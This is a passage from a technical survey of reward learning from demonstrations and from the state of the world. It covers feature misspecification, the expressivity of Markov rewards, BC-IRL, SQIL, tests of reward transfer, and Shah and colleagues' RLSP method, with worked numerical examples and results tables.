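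The figure for the unrestricted class is larger than the number of states, and larger than necessary, because the formula only gives a sufficient number. If all states are equally likely, a table that stores every label and guesses the rest reaches an expected error of 10 percent after about 1,650 draws, but by then it contains labels for about 80 percent of the states.

For any class of two or more rewards, the formula requires more than one example unless ε is above 0.69. An ε that high would mean accepting a reward that mislabels more than two thirds of new states.

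One example is too little for the unrestricted class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that when a class allows every labelling of a set of states, the labels of half of them give no information about the rest. After seeing the label of one of 1,024 equally likely states, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 49.95 percent for some true reward, which is about the same as guessing.

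If the reward is a conjunction, one example still leaves open whether each other state is acceptable. If Alice labels one state acceptable, 1,024 conjunctions fit her label, because a conjunction can either require each of the ten attributes to have its observed value or ignore it. One of them accepts every state and another accepts only the observed state. Mohri describes an algorithm that starts with every possible requirement and drops those that an acceptable example violates. After one acceptable example, it keeps all ten requirements that the state meets, which gives the degenerate reward that accepts only that state. If a second acceptable example differs from the first in four attributes, six requirements remain, and 16 states meet them.

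To infer more from one example, the developers need an assumption about which of the remaining rewards are probable. If all 1,024 conjunctions are equally probable, a state that differs from the observed one in a single attribute has a 50 percent chance of being acceptable. If the developers know that Alice cares about exactly one attribute, but not which, only ten candidates remain and the chance rises to 90 percent. That increase comes from the assumption about Alice, which a single example can't confirm.

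The calculation applies to error-free labels and rewards of 0 or 1, but the number of features also matters in IRL. Arora and Doshi describe two early methods that learn weights on features from demonstrations. The number of demonstrations these methods need depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

### Wrong and missing features

These savings depend on the class containing the true reward, or something close to it. If the features leave out what Alice cares about, the model assigns the reward or penalty to whichever features occurred alongside it. Suppose Alice walks round a rug because the rug is wet, and the robot has a feature for rugs but none for wetness. The robot learns a penalty for rugs, so it will avoid dry rugs and walk across wet tiles.

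Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. Suppose Alice makes 100 comparisons on each side of the room, always choosing the intact vase on the left and the broken one on the right. The best-fitting weight on "intact" in the additive model is 0, and more data only reduces the uncertainty around that estimate. The model then implies with high confidence that she doesn't care whether the vase is intact, although her choices are perfectly consistent.

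*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that such methods fail because they consider which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot estimate how well its hypotheses can explain what the person did, and use that estimate when deciding how to learn from it. The researchers demonstrated this on a robot arm with seven joints. In the vase example, the robot could notice that its best hypothesis predicts Alice's choices no better than a coin flip. After one comparison on the left, however, a positive weight on "intact" fits perfectly, so the robot has no sign that its hypotheses are inadequate.

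Adding features also has risks. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested distractor features, which don't affect the true reward but may be correlated with it in the data. With distractors, agents trained on the learned reward ended up much further from the behaviour in the reward model's training data.

A correct feature can also mislead a robot whose model of the world is wrong. Shah's example is a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but does not know that vases gather dust by themselves. When it sees a dusty vase, it infers that Alice wants the vase to be dusty. It expects vases to stay clean, so the expected value of "dusty" is 0 while the observed value is 1, and the update raises the weight. If it knew that vases gather dust, it would expect a value near 1 and hardly change the weight. A robot with no feature for dust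 would not make this mistake, but it could never learn that somebody likes clean vases.

### Tasks that no reward on single states can express

Even a table has an approximation error for some tasks. The standard reward function in reinforcement learning is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and perhaps the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward.

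One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot passes through the hall and the kitchen once a day whatever it does, and can play music or stay quiet in each. Alice wants music in exactly one room, and either will do. Let a and b be the rewards for music and quiet in the hall, and c and d those in the kitchen. The acceptable totals are a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones are a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable totals can't both be higher than the two unacceptable ones. Additive features had the same problem, but here the reward already has a separate number for every state and action.

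In a blog post about the paper, Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position on the grid.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward in a finite environment, or reports that none exists.

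The result depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state. If Alice were content with clockwise laps only, a reward would exist. They use a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. Under this test, most tasks that combine several objectives other than by a weighted sum have no Markov reward. For example, Alice may judge the robot by whichever of cooking and cleaning it does worse. The robot's best next action then depends on how much of each it has done so far. Another example is the instruction always to be able to return to the starting point, which concerns what the robot could do as well as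 what it does.

The usual solution is to give the reward a memory. A reward machine does this with a small set of memory states and rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on these moves. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that a reward that depends on history becomes Markov again once the state includes the memory. For the laps, the memory could record "not started", "clockwise" or "anticlockwise". This triples the number of states, so a table has three times as many parameters to learn. If the memory kept the full history instead, the number of parameters would grow exponentially with the length of the history.

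### Do features contain values?

If one observation teaches so little without good features, it matters where the features come from. Shah wrote in 2019 that he wasn't sure whether features are more like empirical facts or more like values. He thought there seemed to be very natural ways to understand the world that imply certain features, and that a powerful AI system would probably have those features. But he also suspected that they might seem natural only because people use them.

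One argument for treating features as facts is that people with opposite preferences can share them. Whether a vase is broken is a fact, and someone who likes broken vases can use the same feature with the opposite weight. A system could then learn its features from data about the world and need human evidence only for the weights. Lindner and colleagues relied on this division when they learned features from simulator data.

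But someone or something has to choose the features and set their scale. Arora and Doshi describe each feature in IRL as an attempt to model some aspect of the expert's preferences, so a designer's list of features already reflects a view of what people might care about. Scale also affects how much the reward changes. If "intact" took the value 2 instead of 1, one gradient step would change the reward of an intact vase four times as much, because both the weight change and the feature value would double. Plenty of varied data can correct a poor scale, but it can't make up for a missing feature that Alice cares about.

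Features that a neural network learned from text can also carry preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. The reward models scored single-word answers to 54 questions, such as what the greatest thing ever is. On the positively worded questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one model scored variations of "Love" highest and the other "Freedom".

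The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any reward-model training. This doesn't show that the features caused the difference, because a reward model inherits all the parameters of the language model, including those that made some words more probable than others. Both families can also represent love and freedom, but they differed in emphasis. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five words about relationships and none about agency, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

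Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. They used two datasets, one with about 77,000 comparisons, and found the inherited difference surprisingly durable. A few observations would presumably do even less to remove it.

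## Rewards that fit the demonstrations and fail elsewhere

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put an agent on a flat plane and gave it four demonstrations, each running from a different corner to a goal at the centre in five steps. The reward was a neural network that took the agent's position as input. Maximum-entropy methods learned high rewards along the four demonstrated paths, which form an X, and uniformly low rewards everywhere else. The network could have learned a reward that rises smoothly towards the goal from every direction. With the X-shaped reward, an agent that starts between two of the arms gets hardly any indication of which way to go.

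### Why the path gets the reward

An agent could reach the goal with either shape, but the maximum-entropy likelihood is higher for the X. Suppose ten equally short routes lead from a corner to the centre, and the expert took one. A reward based only on distance to the goal gives all ten the same total, so the model gives the expert's route a probability of 10 percent. If the reward adds 3 for that route, the probability rises to e³/(e³ + 9), or about 69 percent. A network that can represent this bonus will fit the demonstration better by including it, even if the expert picked the route for no reason. With only a few demonstrations, the data may contain no other route that would count against the bonus.

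Each training update raises the reward of the expert's trajectories and lowers the reward of the trajectories that the model predicts. Large problems have too many possible trajectories to sum over, so the algorithm usually estimates the predicted trajectories from the current policy's behaviour. If neither the expert nor the policy visits a state, its reward changes only when the network generalises to it from other states. Once the policy visits the same states as the expert, the increases and decreases cancel and learning stops, whatever the reward is elsewhere.

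Adversarial methods turn this separation into a classification problem. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The agent earns more reward the more its behaviour looks like the expert's to the classifier. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) adds more structure by building the classifier's score from two functions:

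$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that g represents the reward itself, while h absorbs contributions that depend on how the environment responds to actions. For example, h can absorb the amounts that cancelled on Alice's rug. Developers discard h after training and take g to new environments. But g can still be high on the demonstrated paths and low elsewhere. Szot and colleagues kept only g when they tested AIRL, and g had the X shape too.

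### Correcting the reward through the policy

BC-IRL evaluates a reward by training a policy on it and measuring how much the policy's actions differ from the expert's. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a policy directly to reduce this error, whereas BC-IRL uses the error only to change the reward.

In each round, the agent first acts in the environment with its current policy. The algorithm scores the states it visited with the current reward and adjusts the policy to collect more of that reward. It then compares the new policy's actions at the demonstrated states with the expert's actions. Finally, it works backwards through the policy update to find out how each reward parameter contributed to the error. If θ stands for the reward's parameters and φ′ (phi) for the policy's parameters after the update, the slope of the error at a demonstrated state s with expert action a is:

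$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = 2\,(\pi_{\phi'}(s) - a)\;\frac{\partial \pi_{\phi'}(s)}{\partial \phi'}\;\frac{\partial \phi'}{\partial \theta}$$

Here π_φ′(s) is the action the updated policy chooses. The last factor measures how a change in the reward would have changed the policy update.

Suppose the expert moved one metre to the right from some position. The agent's policy draws its step from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one metre. From that position, the agent tries one step half a metre to the right and another half a metre to the left. Neither landing point is in the demonstration, and both have a reward of 0. A standard policy update of size 1 moves the mean by the average of each step's reward times its displacement, which is 0.25 times the difference between the right and left rewards. Both rewards are 0, so the mean stays at zero and the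 squared error is 1.

Either a higher reward on the right or a lower reward on the left would have reduced this error. The slopes are −0.5 and 0.5, so one correction of size 1 sets the right reward to 0.5 and the left reward to −0.5. The same two trials would then move the aim a quarter of a metre to the right and reduce the squared error to about 0.56. Maximum-entropy IRL with a tabular reward would have lowered the reward equally at both landing points, because the agent visited both and the expert visited neither.

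Exploration makes the reward informative away from the demonstrated paths. The rewards of the states the agent reaches while exploring determine how its policy changes. If those rewards are all equal, the policy learns nothing useful from them and its actions at the demonstrated states stay wrong. That error then changes the rewards in the explored region.

The method still depends on similarity. An experience far from every demonstration can affect the policy's actions at the demonstrated states only if the policy shares some parameters between the two, as a neural network does. If every state had its own parameters, a trial that never passed through a demonstrated state would produce no correction.

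### Tests with new starts and goals

Szot and colleagues froze each learned reward and used it to train a policy from scratch for five million steps. They did this from the original starting positions and, separately, from new positions that did not overlap with them. They compared methods including guided cost learning, which estimates the maximum-entropy sum from sampled trajectories, and the method from *f-IRL* (2020), which matches the distribution of states that the expert visits. The table shows the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, with the standard error over three runs.

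| Method | Original starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, computed exactly | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

The rewards from AIRL and f-IRL worked well from the original starts, so a test limited to those starts would have missed the problem. On the new starts, the standard errors for AIRL and exact maximum-entropy IRL are larger than the averages, which makes their ranking unreliable. Longer training helped an agent trained on AIRL's reward, which ended at a distance of 0.08 after 15 million steps because it eventually found the high reward where the arms of the X meet. The reward's maximum was in nearly the right place, but the reward gave the agent too little guidance on the way there.

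The second task used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets lay in a cube with 20-centimetre sides. In the hardest test, the cube had 55-centimetre sides, so only about 5 percent of its volume lay inside the original cube. New policies trained with BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for AIRL's. On the original targets, BC-IRL had succeeded 100 percent of the time and AIRL 96 percent.

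AIRL's reward was no better there than copying the expert. Behavioural cloning reached 35 percent and GAIL's policy 37 percent without any new training, and AIRL's policy reached 38 percent. With an intermediate cube of 40 centimetres, AIRL's reward did clearly better, at 94 percent against 57 percent for its policy.

The number of demonstrations mattered less than the method. With five demonstrations instead of 100, BC-IRL reached 69 percent in the hardest test and AIRL reached 42 percent. Szot and colleagues also tried a single demonstration, on a task in which three robot fingers each had to reach a target. When the starting positions varied most, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended about half as far from the target as those trained on AIRL's (0.006 against 0.012). These starts were small random variations around the demonstrated one, so the result is weak evidence of how a reward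 learned from one demonstration would generalise to a very different situation.

BC-IRL did worse when an obstacle blocked the way to the centre of the plane. The policy that learned alongside the reward ended 0.08 from the centre, but new policies trained on the finished reward ended 0.62 away when they began at the original starting points and 0.79 away when they began at new ones. With the new starting points, exact maximum-entropy IRL ended 0.83 away, and its difference from BC-IRL is well within the margin of error. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal did better than BC-IRL's.

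The method also requires a learning algorithm whose policy update is differentiable with respect to the reward, which excludes popular value-based algorithms such as soft actor-critic. A version that planned with a perfect model of the environment worked on the open plane but failed to learn a reward when the obstacle was present. High learning rates for the policy also reduced performance, and average success on the arm's original targets fell as low as 2 percent in one setting.

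### When a reward of 1 and 0 is enough

If the agent only has to imitate the expert, even the degenerate reward can work. In soft Q imitation learning (*SQIL*; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking a demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else. The method stores the demonstrations in the agent's memory with a reward of 1, adds the agent's own experiences with 0, and draws half of each training batch from each group.

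The agent learns to return to the demonstrated states because reinforcement learning estimates future reward as well as immediate reward. Suppose a demonstrated step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A state one step before it has a value of at least 0.9, and a state two steps before it has at least 0.81, although both have a reward of 0. The agent returns to the demonstrated path by moving towards states with higher values. Behavioural cloning has no such mechanism, because it learns which actions to take in the demonstrated states without accounting for where they lead.

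Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car racing game by turning the car 90 degrees at the start, facing it off the track. None of the demonstrations included this position. The agent trained with SQIL made a tight turn through the grass back onto the road and scored 375 points on average, compared with 480 for the expert. The agent trained with behavioural cloning tended to drive straight ahead into the grass and scored −45. When the car started in its usual direction, SQIL scored 704 and behavioural cloning scored 698.

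A second experiment used a lunar lander that started in a position the demonstrations never visited. SQIL landed 89 percent of the time. Success fell to 41 percent when the discount factor was set to 0, which stopped values from spreading backwards, and to 12 percent without the agent's own experiences. The reward contained no information about how to recover, so the agent had to learn this by acting in the environment.

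SQIL therefore suits cases where the agent can practise in the environment where it will work and the task stays the same. If Alice puts a vase on the route she once demonstrated, the robot still earns 1 for the step that breaks it. If she wants the robot to go to a different door, the reward still leads it to the old one. Reddy and colleagues describe SQIL as an alternative to learning a reward and leave recovering the expert's reward function to future work.

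A learned network can also do worse than zeros by giving a high reward to a state unrelated to the task. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a tree of choices in which the expert always turns left. The learned reward gives 1 to the expert's endpoint and, by mistake, to another endpoint. To find all the reward, the agent may have to search the whole tree, which has over a billion endpoints after 30 two-way choices. According to the paper, matching the expert only requires comparing policies that visit similar states to the expert's. This reduces the search needed for imitation, but it doesn't correct the reward elsewhere.

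### Retraining from scratch

Researchers often evaluate a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argued in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can hide a reward's inability to train a new policy. They found such failures in rewards learned from preferences, and the severity could depend on the reward model's design and the trajectories it had learned from.

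In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in IRL, even when the environment stayed the same. They gave a GAIL-style method 100 expert trajectories on simulated walking robots, then trained new policies on the final reward it learned. On a four-legged robot, the new policy got a negative true return. On three other robots, the new policies stopped improving well below the expert's performance.

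This happens because these methods save computation by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy, so the reward only has to separate the expert from the current policy. Late in training, that policy already moves much like the expert, and the reward may no longer penalise the mistakes a new policy makes when it starts training.

Sapora and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on behaviour from all earlier policies, averaged several classifiers, and occasionally reset the policy to a random one. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed much better. They also searched for an extra shaping term that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, using up to 64 candidates in each of 300 generations. New policies trained with this term outperformed behavioural cloning on robots with different limb lengths. The search requires so much retraining that it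 makes sense mainly when a simulator that needs little compute is available.

Some learned rewards do pass this test. *f-IRL* reports that, from as few as one expert trajectory, its own method and maximum-entropy IRL learned rewards that could train new policies to near-expert level. This is consistent with the result on the plane, where f-IRL's reward worked from the original starts but failed from new ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested rewards that developers had corrected with human feedback. It reports that new policies trained on them came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when training went on for much longer than it had during the correction.

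Passing a retraining test in the original environment doesn't show that a reward will transfer. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gave networks the true reward for each transition from an expert policy, so the networks didn't have to infer it from behaviour. They still often learned rules that would fail in a changed environment. In one altered grid world, a distorted reward happened to produce a good policy, but the paper describes another change that would reduce the agent's true return to 0.

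### New dynamics and new combinations

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with tabular rewards. They randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions that differed only in their dynamics, the rules for where each action leads. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments, then measured how far its policies fell short of the best possible return in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives this shortfall multiplied by 100. In the first set of training environments, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two, while in the second set some pairs were much more alike than others.

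| Method | Source of demonstrations | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | One environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL reward | One environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| IRL | Ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL | Environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from one environment, a copied policy transferred better than a reward learned by IRL. In the first set, seeing the expert in several environments mattered far more than the choice between copying and IRL. An imitation method that learned one policy across several environments had a shortfall of 4.9 in that set. In the second set, its shortfall was 24.5, no better than that of single-environment IRL. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, imitation and reward learning performed about equally well in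 those environments.

In their mathematical analysis, Villin and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts, as learning theory divides error into estimation and approximation. The first part shrinks with more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals, such as the reward of a state the expert could never reach, so repeating the same demonstrations does not reduce it.

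In a second experiment, the algorithm chose among 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three possible goals, and it often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert followed a maximum-entropy policy, so it wandered at random when it could not reach a goal. This wandering showed that the other squares it could reach were all equally good. With a tabular reward, the algorithm can't infer that from the demonstrated routes, because each square has its own parameters. When the algorithm selected the mazes, 20 demonstrations gave results as good as 100 from a fixed rotation through them. The experiments used only small environments and assumed that the expert's degree of randomness was known.

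*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) changed goals as well as dynamics. Its simulated robots might have met a certain level of friction and a certain target speed in training, but never together. The reward consists of two learned similarity scores. One compares the robot's state with expert states under the same dynamics, and the other with expert states that had the same goal. Across four robots, policies trained on this reward achieved 93 to 97 percent of the expert's return on new combinations. An earlier method with one shared representation achieved 96 to 98 percent when only the dynamics changed, but only 50 to 57 percent on the new combinations.

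These results relied on labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, and on 20 percent of the states in one expert trajectory from each new combination. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the return fell from 95 percent of the expert's to 53 percent when this share was cut to 10 percent, and to 27 percent when it was cut to 5 percent. Without any expert states from the new combination, all four methods compared scored between 3 and 6 percent.

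## Learning a reward from a single state of the world

In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot could infer what people want from the state of their environment, without seeing a demonstration. A robot that has just arrived in Alice's living room hasn't seen what she did there, but the room's condition partly reflects what she wants because she has been living in it. An intact vase is evidence that she cares about it, because she would probably have knocked it over by now if she didn't.

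Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers the histories that could have led to the room's present state and searches for a reward that makes this state probable. People reason in a similar way. In a plain-language account of a later version of the algorithm, Lindner and colleagues describe walking into a room with an elaborate house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one before will still take care not to knock it down, because somebody must have put a lot of effort into it.

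### The probability of an intact vase

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once a day for ten days. Two routes are equally short, and one of them goes through the vase. For simplicity, each crossing is a separate Boltzmann-rational choice. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 50 percent chance of surviving each crossing and about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving all ten. If breaking it reduces her reward by 3 units, she takes the safe route about 95 percent of the time, and the vase has about a 62 percent chance of surviving all ten crossings. An intact vase is therefore about 630 times as probable under the second reward as under the first.

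If one of the routes crossed a carpet instead, and her steps left no trace, the room would look the same whichever route she took, so its state would give no evidence about carpets.

RLSP extends this calculation to any reward that is linear in a given list of features. The likelihood of the observed state s₀ is the total probability of all the histories that end in it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

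Each history starts T steps before the robot arrives, in some state s₋T. The policy π gives the probability that Alice takes action a_t, and 𝒯 gives the probability that this action leads to the next state. The reward weights θ affect the likelihood only through Alice's policy, which comes from maximum causal entropy IRL.

To improve the weights, the algorithm follows the slope of the log-likelihood:

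$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories}} p(\text{history} \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

For each history, the algorithm computes the update that IRL would make if that history were a demonstration. It then averages these updates, weighting each by the probability of its history given the observed state and the current reward. If the environment is deterministic, the update for a history is the sum of the features along it minus the sum expected under the current policy from the same starting state.

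For example, suppose Alice crossed the room once, and the penalty for breaking the vase starts at 0. There is a 50 percent chance that she started at a point where one of two equally good routes breaks the vase. Otherwise, she started on the far side of the room and never came near the vase. Half of the crossings from the first point would have broken the vase, so finding it intact lowers the probability that she started there to 1/3. With a step size of 1, a recorded safe crossing from the first point would raise the penalty by 1/2, while a crossing from the far side would leave it unchanged. Weighting these two changes by the probability of each starting point raises the penalty by 1/3 of 1/2, or 1/6.

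Listing the histories quickly becomes impractical. With five actions, ten steps allow almost ten million sequences. In small environments, Shah and colleagues avoid listing them by working one time step at a time. For each state, they store only the total probability of the histories that reach it and the combined gradient of those histories. They also put a Gaussian prior on the weights to keep the inferred reward finite.

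Jeon and colleagues proposed scoring a state by the average reward of all the histories that end in it, with each history counted equally. If two histories end in the same state and have total rewards of 4 and 0, the state's score is 2. RLSP instead gives much less weight to histories that Alice would hardly have chosen. It would give the first history about 55 times the weight of the second if both started in the same place and every action had only one possible outcome.

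### What the dynamics and the features contribute

The dynamics let the algorithm separate what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway. If a cleaner replaced any broken vase every night, the robot would find an intact vase no matter what Alice wanted, and the inferred penalty would be zero. Without the dynamics, a robot could only look for patterns in the state and preserve them. Shah pointed out in 2019 that such a robot might stop people from putting up warning signs near cliffs, since most cliffs don't have any.

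The hand-written features determine which preferences the robot can infer. In the room with the vase, they record the number of broken vases, whether somebody is standing on a carpet, and, for each door, whether somebody is there. With so few weights, the reward can't single out the observed state, as a table with a separate reward for each state could.

The algorithm uses the two kinds of knowledge together. One of the test environments has a toy train that circles a track, with a separate feature for each position of the train. The algorithm could have used these features to reward the exact position where the robot found the train. It gave them no weight because, under the environment's dynamics, the train moves by itself and would be somewhere on the track whatever Alice preferred.

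### Five test environments

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds. In each, they instructed the robot with a reward function that left out part of the true reward. The robot maximised a weighted sum of this reward and the inferred one. Maximising only the inferred reward would not have been an interesting test, because a robot that starts in the highest-rated state can just stay there.

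The researchers compared RLSP with three other methods. The first followed the instruction alone. The second added a penalty for any change in the features of the observed state. The third, relative reachability (Krakovna et al., 2018), penalises actions that make other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. They tuned the balance between the instruction and the added term for every method.

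| Environment | Instruction only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete instruction | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
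| Batteries, incomplete instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Room with faraway vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases, and the robot walked round the vase to the purple door. In the second environment, the train broke if the robot stepped on it. The penalty for changed features led the robot to break the train immediately to keep it in the same place. RLSP avoided this by giving no weight to the train's position.

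The other two successes required the robot to change something. In the apple environment, the instruction gave zero reward everywhere, and the only hint was a basket that contained two apples. The basket had been empty when Alice started, so RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in it, and the robot harvested more. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, because a penalty for change never gives the robot a reason to start a task.

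In the battery environment, the toy train stopped after ten steps without a new battery. Alice had started with two batteries, and the robot found one battery and a running train. Even when the instruction mentioned only the purple door, the robot with RLSP's reward kept the train supplied. But the algorithm also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting fewer batteries explains the missing one almost as well as wanting the train to run. This did no harm in the test, but a household robot with the same reward might throw away spare batteries.

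In the last room, the vase was on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, so Alice would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not. RLSP therefore gave broken vases a weight of almost zero, and the robot walked through the vase. Both penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did.

Lindner and colleagues later tested their version in the same room and considered the near-zero weight correct, since the vase's survival is hardly any evidence of what Alice wants. That is a fair judgement of the inference, but the robot still breaks a vase that she may well have wanted to keep. A safe robot would need some other reason to leave things alone when it has little evidence of what someone wants.

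### Where Alice started and how long she was there

In those tests, the algorithm knew Alice's starting state. A real robot usually wouldn't, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which treats every starting state as equally probable. This fixed the algorithm's failure in the faraway vase test. Alice might now have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she had avoided it.

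Not knowing the starting state also corrected a mistake in the first room. With a known starting state, the few plausible routes mostly crossed carpets, so RLSP inferred a small reward for standing on carpets. With many possible starting states, plenty of routes missed the carpets, and this reward fell to about zero. The penalty for broken vases also shrank, because many of the added histories gave Alice no chance to break one. The robot behaved as well as before except in the room with the faraway vase.

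The length of the history, T, matters more. In the ten-day example, a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1 on the penalty gives a best estimate of about 1.6. If the robot assumed that Alice had crossed the room only once, the estimate would be about 0.4. Assuming too long a history raises the estimate and makes the robot more careful with the vase.

Overestimating T is harmful when inferring tasks. Someone who collected two apples in ten steps seems to like apples, but if the robot assumes they had a hundred steps, they could have collected many more and apparently didn't want them. In the battery environment, if Alice had been there for a hundred steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and no reward explains that well. In these tests, a wrong T at worst reduced performance to the level achieved with the instruction alone. The researchers warned that this might not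 hold outside grid worlds, where people make long plans and a robot may see only the middle of one.

The likelihood formula also treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plan. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes having boxes in the living room.

### What a state leaves out

The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while an instruction usually requires some change. Adding the two is a crude way to resolve this conflict. Shah and colleagues also tried using the instruction as the centre of the prior on Alice's reward, which performed about as well, though perhaps slightly less reliably. They suggested that future work might split the inferred reward into Alice's own task, such as going to the black door, and the conditions she respects along the way, such as not breaking vases, so that the robot could adopt only the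 conditions. There is no obvious way to make this split from a single history, but there might be one from the histories of several people who have different tasks and respect the same conditions.

Some preferences don't affect the state of the world because nobody had to act on them. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer this preference. The state can also be misleading. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so its state could wrongly suggest that he likes it messy. They also note that many people usually shape the same environment, each limited by what the others do, whereas their model includes only one person.

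A person may also be bad at getting what they want. Someone new to a kitchen, for example, might leave it in a state that reflects their mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which an observer watches somebody who is still learning to act well. They proved guarantees for some ways of inferring the learner's reward and showed that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their observer sees the learner act over time, whereas a robot that sees only one state has no sequence of actions in which to notice that Alice was improving.

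### Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP's step-by-step sum works only if the algorithm can go through every state, which is impossible for a simulated robot whose joints can have any angle and speed. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues introduced Deep RLSP, which samples histories instead of computing the complete sum. It starts from the observed state and works backwards using two neural networks. An inverse policy predicts the action that led to the state, and an inverse dynamics model predicts the state before that action. Repeating both predictions ten times produces a ten-step history.

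The algorithm then goes to the earliest state of this history and simulates forwards, using a policy trained on the current reward. The weights change by the difference in features between the two sets of trajectories:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t)\right]$$

Here φ is the feature function, α is the learning rate, and 𝔼 is the average over the sampled trajectories, 200 in each direction. The first term describes what Alice must have done, and the second describes what she would do if she had the current reward.

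Suppose the current reward favours broken vases, and the robot finds an intact one. With a history of ten steps, each trajectory has eleven states. The vase is intact throughout the backward trajectory, but in the forward trajectory the policy breaks it by the fourth state, so it is broken in eight. Subtracting the forward count of broken states from the backward count gives −8, so with the researchers' learning rate of 0.01, the weight on "broken" falls by 0.08. The updates stop when the forward and backward trajectories have the same average features.

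This formula leaves out the exact gradient's correction for chance outcomes. The experiments used an almost deterministic simulator, so the omission probably mattered little there.

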